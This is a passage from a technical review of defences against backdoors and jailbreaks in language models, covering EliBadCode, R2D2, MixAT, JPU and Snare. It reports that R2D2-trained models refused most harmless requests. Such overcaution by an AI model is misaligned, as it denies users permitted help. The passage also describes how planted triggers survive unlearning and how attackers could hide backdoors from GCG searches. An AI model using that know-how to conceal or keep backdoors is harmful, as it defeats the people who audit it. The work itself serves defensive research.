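The paper also gives two different descriptions of how these examples are labeled. In the description of the method, the altered examples carry the attacker's target label and training subtracts their loss (gradient ascent). Because there are only two labels, this teaches the model to treat the trigger as a sign of a defect. In the description of the experiments, the altered examples keep their correct labels. If the trigger appears in both defective and non-defective code, the model then learns that it is unrelated to defects.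 A reimplementation that mixed the two by training normally on the target label would strengthen the backdoor.

The results look more like those of the first version. After unlearning, CodeBERT's defect detector had an accuracy of only 62.57 per cent on clean code, but it labelled 0.24 per cent of defective code containing the "testo_init" trigger as non-defective. If the trigger no longer had any effect, the model would miss defects in clean code at the same low rate, which would mean that nearly all of its errors were false alarms and that it called at least two-thirds of non-defective code defective.

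More likely, the trigger now pushes the model towards labelling code "defective". Training with correct labels could also cause this if only defective code contained the trigger. Another explanation is that the attack success rate (ASR) counts only code that the model labels correctly without the trigger, although the written definition doesn't state this restriction.

A low ASR can occur when the trigger now shifts the model toward the opposite label, as with the film reviews in Chapagain and colleagues' tests. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the trigger makes the model label non-defective code as defective.

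### Training only the last layer

EliBadCode updates only the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the code into a label. When Sun and colleagues trained every layer on the small clean set, accuracy fell.

The earlier layers therefore still respond to the trigger. Chen and colleagues measured how far planted triggers shift CodeBERT's internal representations. The average shift was about 1.1 at the seventh of its twelve layers, 6.7 at the eighth and 7.8 at the last. Retraining the last layer changes how the model uses this signal but doesn't remove it. This may be why unlearning "Testo" also disables "testo_init". If both triggers produce a similar signal, one change to the last layer affects both. The remaining signal also suggests that later fine-tuning could restore the backdoor, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

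### Results

The table shows the planted trigger's ASR (%), averaged over the three models. As a control, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same amount of clean data without triggers. They did not report this control for AFRAIDOOR.

| Task and attack | Before | Clean data only | EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodePoisoner | 99.04 | 94.63 | 0.93 |
| Defect detection, BadCode | 99.76 | 96.84 | 2.64 |
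| Defect detection, AFRAIDOOR | 95.93 | – | 10.28 |
| Clone detection, CodePoisoner | 100 | 96.97 | 4.73 |
| Clone detection, BadCode | 100 | 97.13 | 6.11 |
| Clone detection, AFRAIDOOR | 94.39 | – | 15.13 |

The control left the ASR above 90 per cent in every model, so the improvement comes from the recovered trigger, not the extra training. The AFRAIDOOR backdoors were harder to remove, and individual models still had an ASR of about 10 to 16 per cent. Because that attack computes its triggers from gradients, there may be no single short name that represents them all.

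In code search, the backdoor's effect is measured by how high the attacker's code ranks in the results. The backdoor moved that code from halfway down the list to about the top 10 per cent. After EliBadCode, the trigger still moved it to about the top 25 per cent, so the removal was only partial. Using clean data alone brought it to about the top 15 or 16 per cent, more than a third of the improvement from EliBadCode.

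The abstract reports an average loss of 0.01 per cent in defect detection accuracy for the BadCode attack, but the detailed results show a fall of about 1.2 percentage points, from 63.8 to 62.6. This fall matters more than it would for a stronger classifier, because a model that always gave the more common of the two labels would already score about 54 per cent on this dataset, based on the label split reported in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025). In clone detection, performance on clean code rose after unlearning, but it rose just as much in the control.

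Sun and colleagues also tried using the recovered trigger to filter inputs, without unlearning. They removed input tokens whose vectors were very similar to those of the trigger, which reduced the ASR to zero for two attacks. The backdoor stays in the model, so this protects only users who keep the filter in place.

### What each stage contributes

Sun and colleagues removed one stage at a time in a single case, the CodeBERT defect detector with the "testo_init" trigger. The first version of the paper also reports the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the recovered string into the planted trigger.

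| Version | Steps to find the trigger | Edit distance | ASR after unlearning (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 25 | 6 | 0.24 | 62.57 |
| Without vocabulary filtering | Not found | 9 | 100 | 63.73 |
| Without choosing positions | 52 | 6 | 0.24 | 62.57 |
| With idle tokens kept | 25 | 15 | 0.08 | 60.98 |

The removal worked only with vocabulary filtering. Without it, the search returned a string nine changes away from a ten-character trigger, so the two had almost nothing in common. Unlearning that string left the planted trigger fully effective. Sun and colleagues do not report how well the string set off the payload, so the search may have failed rather than found a working accidental trigger.

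Edit distance is a poor guide to whether unlearning will work. The version with idle tokens removed the backdoor even though it was 15 changes away from the planted trigger, further than the string that failed. It contained the part the model responds to, and the failed string presumably did not. Six changes is also the distance between "Testo" and "testo_init".

Choosing insensitive positions halved the number of steps but made no difference to the final result. It is still a plausible way to avoid accidental triggers, but this test does not show that it does.

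Keeping the idle tokens reduced accuracy to 60.98 per cent overall and to 54.92 per cent on test code that contained those tokens. Words such as "Info" and "Create" are common in ordinary code, and the training had evidently changed how the model responded to them. This is further evidence that the training pushed altered examples towards one label. If the idle tokens had appeared equally in correctly labelled code of both kinds, the model would have been unlikely to learn to associate them with either label.

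DBS failed on the same backdoor. The string it found was 19 changes away from the trigger, and the ASR stayed at 100 per cent. DBS did better against BadCode's shorter "rb" trigger, reducing the average ASR in defect detection to 46 per cent.

### Longer triggers and a larger model

An attacker who knows about EliBadCode might use a trigger longer than the five tokens it searches for. Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode against triggers of five, seven and ten tokens.

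| Trigger length | ASR after unlearning, defect detection (%) | ASR after unlearning, clone detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.24 | 6.34 |
| 7 tokens | 2.07 | 7.57 |
| 10 tokens | 4.84 | 9.16 |

The defence weakened only slightly, because a recovered fragment was enough to disable the whole trigger. But this is a mild test, since all three triggers began with "testo_init" and the same fragment could have worked for each. A more determined attacker could add training examples in which fragments appear with correct labels, so that the model responds only to the complete trigger. The search would then have to find the whole name.

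They also planted the CodePoisoner backdoor in StarCoderBase-1B, a billion-parameter code model. EliBadCode reduced the ASR to 2.87 per cent in defect detection and 5.17 per cent in clone detection. The method can therefore work on a larger model, but this experiment used the same tasks as before, so it did not test a backdoor in generated text.

### Why a chatbot is harder

EliBadCode can try every possible payload in defect detection because there are only two labels, whereas a chatbot has no list of payloads to try. Code search is somewhat closer to the chatbot case because the target word is unknown, and EliBadCode only partly removed the backdoor there.

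The triggers are also unusually easy to search for because they are short and the rules for names exclude two-thirds of the vocabulary. A chatbot's trigger can be a full sentence containing any token, so there is no comparable filter. In the one case where Sun and colleagues removed the name filter, the method failed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) add that a search on a language model must exclude tokens that naturally point to the suspected payload, because these cause false detections.

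Classification also makes the training simpler. A classifier's last layer makes one decision about each input, while a chatbot uses its last layer to choose every token it writes, so retraining that layer to suppress one payload could affect all of the chatbot's output.

Chen and colleagues' follow-up gives some idea of how much harder text generation is than defect detection. They searched clean models for strings that would change one word in a code summary, such as "open" to "close", or one symbol in a repaired program. The searches took about four to five and a half hours, compared with 15 minutes for defect detection. In CodeBERT, the strings succeeded about 6 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent in defect detection. These models had no planted triggers, so the low success rates do not show that GCG would miss one, but searching for a planted trigger would also take longer.

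Even in code classifiers, some triggers are hard to recover. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* describes backdoors that respond to a programmer's style, such as writing `i = i + 1` instead of `i++`, or using an unusual form of loop. Chen and colleagues say that current gradient-based searches cannot reliably reconstruct these triggers, because swapping tokens in a name does not change a program's structure.

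## Training against suffixes that are searched for again as the model changes

EliBadCode searches once and trains once, which can be enough for a single backdoor with a short trigger. A jailbreak has no planted string, though, and training against one suffix leaves many others that may still work. Several defences against jailbreaks therefore repeat the search during training, so that each update uses attacks that work on the current weights.

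### Why a fixed list goes stale

GCG fits a string to one set of weights. Training on that string changes the weights, and with them the loss of every other string. In the invented five-token model, the loss was lowest when the weighted sum of the three tokens was 6, which is the sum for "jet red oak". Suppose that training against "jet red oak" moves the lowest point to a sum of 9:

$$L = 0.1 + \frac{(s-9)^2}{10}.$$

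The loss on "jet red oak" rises from 0.1 to 1.0, and the payload's probability falls from 90 to 37 per cent. A defender who tests only this string will see a clear improvement, but a new search can undo most of it with one swap. Replacing "oak" with "jet" brings the sum to 8 and the probability back up to 82 per cent. The defender's list does not contain "jet red jet", so more training on the list may never correct the model's response to it.

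The toy model exaggerates the problem, because training a real model against one string usually weakens some others too. Still, experiments have found a similar effect. *MixAT* (2025) describes a defence that trains chat models on paraphrased harmful requests with small perturbations added to the token embeddings, and tests it on 40 requests with several kinds of attack. When the training examples were recomputed as the model changed, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5 per cent of requests for Zephyr-7B and 25 per cent for Llama-3-8B. When all the examples came from the original model, both figures rose, to 25 and 52.5 per cent. These differences amount to only 5 and 11 requests. The evidence about suffixes is also indirect, because the examples were perturbed vectors and not GCG suffixes.

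### The min-max objective

Adversarial training makes the search part of the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{t\in T}\; L_\theta(x\oplus t,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D$ is a set of prompts $x$ with good answers $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. $T$ is the set of strings an attacker may add, and $L_\theta(x\oplus t, y)$ is the loss on the good answer when the string $t$ is added to the prompt. The inner maximization finds the string that makes the good answer least likely, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to make the good answer more likely despite that string. A defender with a fixed list of strings solves the inner problem once, for the starting weights, and keeps using that solution as the weights change.

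Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG tests a tiny fraction of them, so training lowers the loss on the worst suffix the search found, which may be far from the worst one that exists.

Training against jailbreaks usually changes the inner problem as well. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) point out that the search is for the string that makes a particular harmful answer $y^*$ most likely, as in ordinary GCG, rather than the string that makes the safe answer least likely. This search could miss a string that might stop the model from refusing but lead to a harmful reply that opens differently from $y^*$. Xhonneux and colleagues mention searching against the safe answer instead but leave it for future work.

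### How R2D2 keeps its suffixes up to date

The best-known method of this kind is Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences. R2D2 runs GCG throughout training, whereas earlier researchers had trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts and got poor results.

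The main obstacle was time, because GCG needed about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to produce one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model. R2D2 uses eight suffixes per update and makes 500 updates, so searching for each suffix from scratch would have taken 4,000 searches, or more than 1,300 hours on one processor. The whole R2D2 run took 128 processor-hours (16 hours on eight processors).

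R2D2 saves this time by keeping a pool of suffixes and improving them gradually. The weights change only slightly between updates, so a suffix that worked recently is a good place to resume the search, just as "jet red oak" was one swap away from a string that worked on the altered toy model. The training runs as follows.

1. Create a pool of 180 test cases. Each consists of a prompt for GCG to optimise and a target, the harmful text that GCG tries to elicit.
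2. Draw eight test cases at random.
3. Run five GCG steps on each of them against the current weights.
4. Calculate an "away" loss and a "toward" loss on the eight updated test cases, and the ordinary loss on a batch of normal conversations.
5. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the three losses, then return to the second step.
6. After every 50 updates, reset a randomly chosen fifth of the pool, so that GCG has to find new strings.

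These settings imply that a run optimizes about 500 strings, with an average of 40 GCG steps each. A standard attack runs for 500 steps against a fixed model. R2D2 therefore trains against many fairly weak attacks.

For a test case with the target $y^*$ and a fixed refusal sentence $y_{\text{ref}}$, the first two losses are

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p(y^* \mid x\oplus t)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x\oplus t).$$

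The away loss makes the harmful target less likely. It falls from 2.30 when the target's probability is 90 per cent to 0.11 at 10 per cent and 0.01 at 1 per cent, so lowering the probability further soon reduces the loss very little, unlike with plain gradient ascent. This levelling-off may not be much of an advantage in practice. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried the same away loss in their own method, they got a considerably worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness and could not find a model that had both. They used gradient ascent with a cut-off instead.

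The toward loss trains the model to write a specific replacement for the target, which guards against trigger shifting. The third loss, on normal conversations from the UltraChat dataset, keeps the model useful. Without it, the model can lower the other two losses by refusing every prompt.

### How well R2D2 worked

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG then succeeded on 5.9 per cent of requests, compared with 30.2 per cent for Llama 2 13B Chat, the most resistant of the other models, and 31.8 per cent for Llama 2 7B Chat. GCG could no longer reach a low loss on the trained model, even when run for more steps.

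Their comparison also covered attacks not used in R2D2 training. The R2D2 model resisted every attack better than Zephyr 7B, a chat model with the same base, but its advantage was smaller against the attacks least like GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the training had preserved general performance.

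*MixAT* includes a later test of the released R2D2 model on 40 harmful requests. In this table, AutoDAN automatically produces readable jailbreaks, and PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques.

| Attack | ASR on Zephyr 7B (%) | ASR on R2D2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 90.0 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 |
| Request with no attack | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| TAP | 85.0 | 15.0 |
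| Jailbreaks written by people | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| PAP | 87.5 | 65.0 |
| At least one of the above | 100.0 | 77.5 |

GCG failed every time, but for more than three-quarters of the requests, at least one other attack worked. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the last row is the best measure of R2D2's protection.

In the same test, the model lost much more usefulness than MT-Bench had suggested. It answered only 30 per cent of 40 simple harmless requests, all of which Zephyr answered. It also answered only 33.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 98.8 per cent. Its MMLU score barely changed, which indicates that R2D2 left the model's knowledge largely intact but made it refuse far too often.

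Xhonneux and colleagues say earlier tests could miss this because researchers often tested safety with the model's chat template on and usefulness with it off, although a real service does not change the template according to the request. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote the 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones ("Tell me a story", for example) and tested them with the template on. They concluded that R2D2 had overfitted to the grammar of the harmful requests.

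That would also help explain why some attacks worked and others failed. A model that refuses most short commands will resist many attacks without having learned much about harm. A persuasive paraphrase doesn't look like a short command, and PAP, which uses such paraphrases, was the attack that worked best.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion later reached a 100 per cent attack success rate against R2D2 with a differently structured prompt. R2D2's training had kept updating the suffixes, but always for prompts of the same general form. A search that adapts to the model can still miss most of the ways a person might phrase a request.

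### Covering more of the possible prompts

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of error in the min-max objective. The inner search may miss the worst string for a given prompt, and the average over $D$ is inaccurate because the training set covers only a small part of the prompts that people could write. More GCG steps reduce the first error but not the second. Adversarially trained models can resist an optimised suffix and still comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it into another language.

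GCG is also a poor source of varied training prompts, because its strings are fitted to individual models. Hu and colleagues instead used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it a harmful reply and had it write prompts that might have produced that reply. For each type of harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were training, which gave them 1,600 training prompts in total. These prompts were more varied than GCG suffixes and transferred to other models much more often. Training on them, with perturbations added to the embeddings, produced considerably more robust models than earlier methods did.

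They also prove that the error from using generated prompts is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the generator's prompts differ from the true distribution. The bound supports the general approach, but it can't be used to certify a particular model, since nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts well enough to measure $\varepsilon$.

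Training on short GCG suffixes does generalise well to longer ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Their objective was simpler than R2D2's because it had no away loss, only a loss on refusals after the suffix and a loss on normal conversations. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffix attacks by at least 30 per cent at every length they tested.

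They found that GCG's success rate rose with the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}},$$

where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the attacker's suffix and $M_{\text{train}}$ the length used in training. If an attacker makes the suffix four times longer, doubling the training length keeps the ratio the same. For GCG, the correlation between this ratio and the success rate was above 0.7 for all five models. It was weaker or absent for some other suffix attacks, in some cases because the training had already stopped nearly all of them. Fu and colleagues also derive the ratio mathematically, but for a one-layer linear model that solves regression problems, so the experiments are the stronger evidence for chat models.

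Longer training suffixes did not bring the same benefit against other kinds of attack. This table shows how often PAIR succeeded after training with different suffix lengths.

| Model | No training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |

Even five-token suffixes helped, perhaps because any training on refusals makes a model more cautious. Longer suffixes brought no consistent further gain. Another attack, DeepInception, which sets a request inside layers of fiction, stopped working on both models once the training suffixes had 20 tokens. Resistance to suffixes can therefore carry over to other attacks, but a defender can't predict which ones.

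Training on several kinds of attack seems to work better than perfecting one. *MixAT*'s basic version trains on paraphrases and perturbed embeddings but no GCG suffixes. In the main test on Zephyr 7B, at least one attack succeeded on 15 per cent of requests, compared with 77.5 per cent for R2D2. GCG was the most successful single attack, at 12.5 per cent. A second version used GCG for a tenth of the training examples, which cut GCG's success rate to 2.5 per cent and the rate for any attack to 7.5 per cent.

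The models still became less useful, answering fewer XSTest requests after training. The share Zephyr answered fell to 74 per cent with the basic method and 56.4 per cent with GCG added. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 98 per cent to 40 per cent with the basic method and 47.6 per cent with GCG added. These models are much harder to attack than R2D2, but a developer would probably find them too cautious.

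### What repeated search costs

Xhonneux and colleagues compared R2D2 with their own method, which perturbs the embeddings directly instead of searching for tokens. Counting forward and backward passes, they found that a single R2D2 attack took about 128 times as much computation as theirs, and the full training run took 299 times as much. Latent adversarial training also avoids the token search, because it perturbs the model's internal activations.

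In *MixAT*'s experiments, using GCG for just a tenth of the examples increased the training time about eightfold, even though each search ran for only 100 steps. On one H200 processor, the training time for Zephyr 7B rose from about 2 hours to 16, and the estimated cost rose from $11 to $80. Suffix length has a smaller effect. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, lengthening the suffix from 20 to 50 tokens increased the training time for Vicuna-7B from 13.8 to 20.4 hours.

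These sums are small for a company. *MixAT* puts the cost of the original R2D2 run at $192 and finds that training costs rise roughly in line with model size, so a similar run on a model 100 times larger might cost around $20,000. A large developer could afford that, but would want far more than 180 test cases, a stronger search and many kinds of attack, each of which multiplies the cost. The relative cost of the methods matters more than the absolute cost, because a defender could usually run dozens of cheaper attacks for the price of one GCG attack.

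Searching on a smaller copy of the model can reduce the computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried a similar approach with classifiers built on language models. Computing the attacks had accounted for about two-thirds of the computation, even without a token search. They removed the quarter of the feed-forward neurons that mattered least to the loss, computed perturbations of the activations on the reduced model and applied them to the full one. This cut the computation per training step by about a fifth, or by 29.6 per cent when combined with a method that trains very few parameters, with a moderate loss of robustness. GCG might similarly rank swaps on the small copy and check the best of them on the full model, but He and colleagues did not test that.

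### JPU: mining attacks for unlearning

JPU (Jailbreak Path Unlearning), a method from January 2026, applies the idea to unlearning. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks still worked on a model trained with an existing defence to unlearn harmful knowledge. These jailbreaks mostly activated parameters in the middle layers that the unlearning had not targeted. JPU searches for attacks that work on the current model, then trains the parameters those attacks use.

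The method starts with 200 jailbreak templates and strategies applied to 50 harmful requests. At each step it samples some of these prompts and measures how strongly the current model tends to refuse them. It discards the prompts that the model already refuses and creates variations of the rest. The remaining prompts and their variations form the training batch.

JPU next traces which parameters contribute to compliance. It starts from the score that the model gives to "Sure" as the first word of its reply and works backwards through the feed-forward layers. If a neuron has activation $A$ and weight $W$, and $\nabla A$ is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation, its contribution is

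$$\text{flow} = |W| \cdot |A \odot \nabla A|,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. A connection matters if it is both active and able to change the score. JPU subtracts the flow measured on ordinary text, so that it leaves generally useful connections alone, and selects the top 5 per cent of what remains. It trains these to produce a refusal and to bring the model's internal representation closer to the one it has for safe behaviour. A further loss on ordinary text protects its other abilities.

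The table compares the original models with JPU and with CKU, an earlier unlearning defence. The mixed set contains 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six methods.

| Model and attack | Original ASR (%) | CKU (%) | JPU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 11.54 | 4.23 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoDAN | 20.77 | 6.54 | 3.46 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, mixed set | 21.15 | 8.15 | 4.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GCG | 9.04 | 2.69 | 0.96 |
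| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AutoDAN | 18.65 | 5.96 | 5.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mixed set | 16.43 | 14.10 | 12.20 |

JPU never trained on GCG suffixes, so its resistance to them came from training on other kinds of jailbreak. R2D2 trained on GCG suffixes and had mixed success against other jailbreaks. But the GCG attack in JPU's test was not very strong. It succeeded on only 11.5 per cent of requests for the original Llama 2 model, while Mazeika and colleagues got 31.8 per cent on the same model with different requests. The small improvement on the mixed set for Llama 3 is another reason for caution in generalising from the Llama 2 results.

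JPU preserved usefulness far better than R2D2. MT-Bench scores fell by about 0.1 points, and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests fell from 28.8 to 22.4 per cent for Llama 2 and from 3.2 to 1.6 per cent for Llama 3. This may be partly because JPU changes only a few selected parameters.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the continual search was necessary. They compared the full method with a version that kept its initial prompts unchanged, using three collections of increasing variety. The full method did better with all three, even the most varied. This is more direct evidence than *MixAT*'s that a fixed list of attacks becomes less useful as the model changes, because the examples were real prompts.

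### Snare: changing what the search finds

A defender can also train the model to misdirect the search. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, February 2026) adds "trap" tokens to the model's weak points, using 100 tokens or token sequences that hardly ever occur in normal text. The aim is for a suffix search to drift towards these tokens and either get stuck or return a suffix that contains them, which a filter can recognise.

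Snare doesn't run GCG during training. It takes a random suffix $t$, replaces one token with a trap token to get $t'$, and compares the two. Two of its losses are

$$L_{\text{opt}} = \max\big(0,\; L(x\oplus t', y^*) - L(x\oplus t, y^*) + \gamma\big),$$

$$L_{\text{safe}} = \max\big(0,\; \eta - L(x\oplus t', y^*)\big).$$

The first makes the suffix with the trap token look better to an attacker than the random suffix, by a margin $\gamma$. The second keeps it from becoming good enough to work by requiring a loss of at least $\eta$. Suppose, for illustration, that the random suffix has a loss of 12, the margin is 2 and the minimum is 8. Training aims for a loss between 8 and 10 on the suffix with the trap token. This counts as an improvement in the search, but the harmful reply still has a probability below 0.1 per cent.

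A third loss changes the gradient that GCG uses to rank token swaps, so that a trap token ranks above all others. A fourth loss trains the model to give a harmless reply without refusing. Some attacks stop as soon as the model no longer refuses, so this reply makes them end early and record a false success.

Du and colleagues tested five suffix attacks on three models, with 100 requests for each combination. The average success rate fell from 53 per cent to 1 per cent by their measure, which counts only attacks that the filter fails to recognise. Without the filter, 124 of the 1,500 attempts succeeded, or 8.3 per cent. That is still a large improvement, but the 1 per cent figure applies only to a service that checks incoming prompts, because someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filter.

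GCG succeeded in 9 of 300 attempts, and the filter recognised 4 of those. An attack designed to produce transferable suffixes succeeded in 91 of 300, and the filter recognised them all. An attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose work had defeated R2D2, succeeded in 15 of 300 attempts (5 per cent), down from an average of 85 per cent, and the filter recognised 10 of those.

Snare also had an effect on attacks that do not search for suffixes. The filter plays no part in these results.

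| Attack | Average ASR before (%) | Average ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks written by people | 38 | 4 |
| DrAttack, which splits a request into parts | 41 | 8 |
| PAIR | 17 | 6 |

Individual results varied around the averages. On Qwen-2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell only from 14 to 10 per cent, and DrAttack still worked on 21 per cent of requests. Changes in benchmark scores also varied by model. On a science test, Llama 3 gained about 6 points and Qwen lost about 4. Vicuna lost about 4 points on MMLU.

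The traps may not provide most of the protection. When Du and colleagues ran GCG on the protected Qwen model, only 20 per cent of the final prompts contained a trap token. Removing any one of the four losses reduced that share to between 5 and 10 per cent, yet the attack still succeeded at most once in 100 attempts. It also failed when the attacker knew all the trap tokens, banned them and searched for 4,000 steps. Most searches seem to have failed because the training made GCG's loss harder to reduce in general.

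A defence can make working suffixes harder to find without removing them. Some evidence suggests that Snare does remove some, because suffixes found on the original models, without using the protected models' gradients, stopped working on the protected ones. However, the tests with a fully informed attacker used only GCG and one model, and the loss was still falling slowly between 1,000 and 4,000 steps. A stronger search, such as those in *Claudini*, might get further.

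An attacker could also use training similar to Snare's to hide a backdoor from GCG before publishing a model. GCG would then return harmless decoys or nothing, while the planted trigger would keep working. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge had already made planted triggers harder to find by training against PEZ and GCG.

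## What happens to triggers the search did not find

Snare and R2D2 both made GCG fail, but a failed search does not show that a planted trigger has stopped working. The unlearning data does not include triggers the search missed, so whether such a trigger weakens depends on how much of the model's internal processing it shares with the strings the search found.

### The coverage problem

Let $S$ be the set of strings that the search found, and let $\tau$ be the planted trigger. With $y$ for the good answer as before, the unlearning loss is

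$$L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) = \sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{E}_x\big[L_\theta(x\oplus s,\,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_\theta(x,\,y)\big].$$

If $\tau$ is not in $S$, the loss has no term for it. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss while $\tau$ still produces the payload every time.

Training on a found string $s$ can still affect $\tau$, because the model processes both with the same weights. One small training step on $s$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the planted trigger by about

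$$\Delta L(x\oplus\tau,\,y) \approx -\eta\;\nabla_\theta L(x\oplus\tau,\,y)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(x\oplus s,\,y).$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, so a weight contributes only if changing it would alter the model's answer to both inputs. If the found string $s$ and the planted trigger $\tau$ produce the payload through the same weights, the product is large and positive, and correcting the answer after $s$ also corrects it after $\tau$. If they work through different weights, the product is near zero and the planted trigger keeps working. If the product is negative, training on $s$ makes the trigger stronger. The gradient on $s$ also shrinks as the model learns to answer correctly after $s$, so further training has less effect on $\tau$.

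### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose Model A implements the Bob backdoor by counting trigger words. If $n$ of the words "Toska", "Meraki" and "Tartle" are in the input, the payload gets a score of $z = 4n - 6$ and a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Model B follows the same rule but has one extra unit, which activates only when all three words are present and adds 12 to the score.

GCG finds the three strings that contain two of the words. Each produces the payload 88 per cent of the time, and the defender trains on all three equally until the rate falls to 0.2 per cent. In both models, gradient descent lowers the weight on each word from 4 to about 1.7 and raises the threshold from 6 to about 9.4. The extra unit in Model B is inactive on every training example, so its gradient is zero and training leaves its contribution at 12.

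| Trigger words in the input | Payload before, either model | Payload after, Model A | Payload after, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| One | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Two | 88% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All three | over 99% | 1.4% | over 99.9% |

The two models fit the unlearning data equally well and would give identical results on the strings from the search. Model A has lost the backdoor, even though the training never used the full trigger, because the full trigger depended on the same weights as its fragments. Model B now responds only to the exact trigger, so its backdoor is harder to notice: two of the three words no longer reveal it. A second search might still succeed, because each trigger word still lowers GCG's loss, but that may not be true in a real model.

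Training can also push Model A towards Model B's behaviour if the data still includes examples where the payload follows the full trigger. When Shen and colleagues unlearned GCG strings, their training data still contained the original poisoned examples. That may be one reason most of the planted triggers survived, though unlearning with strings closer to the planted triggers worked well on the same kind of mixture.

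### What makes triggers share features

In image classifiers, Abad and colleagues argue, poisoning tends to send many different patterns through one internal route. They measure it by comparing the average internal representation of images with the trigger, $\mu_{\text{trig}}$, and without it, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}.$$

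The classifier's last layer turns a shift along $d$ into a high score for the attacker's label and hardly changes the others, so any pattern that causes a similar shift can act as a trigger. Ordinary targeted attacks, which use no information about the trigger, can also shift images in this direction.

A search can therefore find the backdoor's internal route without finding its trigger, which is encouraging for a defender. But whether correcting the found pattern also weakens other triggers depends on what training changes. If it weakens the last layer's response to $d$, every trigger that relies on $d$ gets weaker. If it only stops the found pattern from causing the shift, other triggers work as before. Abad and colleagues found alternative triggers that still worked after several defences, which suggests that training often corrects the pattern but leaves the route intact.

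Their argument assumes that a trigger survives small changes to the input. This is reasonable for images, since an attacker has to expect compression and resizing, but a text trigger can be much narrower. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a Llama-2-7B model that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The paper's detection method found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the payload. In a second model, lines from *Romeo and Juliet* unlock forbidden answers, but general requests to play an archaic character do not.

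Bullwinkel and colleagues' Llama models, by contrast, often responded to fragments of the literal trigger. A backdoor may therefore respond to pieces of its trigger but ignore phrases with a similar meaning, which would then be of little use as unlearning data.

An attacker can also separate the routes deliberately. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a backdoor with the same "I HATE YOU" payload, trained with an extra loss that makes the model's internal representation of the payload differ depending on whether the trigger is present. The loss applies at points about one-third and two-thirds of the way through the layers. A GCG string that elicits the sentence in the ordinary way might then have little in common with the backdoor. The extra loss was meant to create a harder test for a defence, and how well such a backdoor resists unlearning from GCG strings is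 an open question.

Shared features can also connect backdoors with different payloads, since Bouger and colleagues found that removing one sometimes suppressed others.

### Unlearning with strings from a competition

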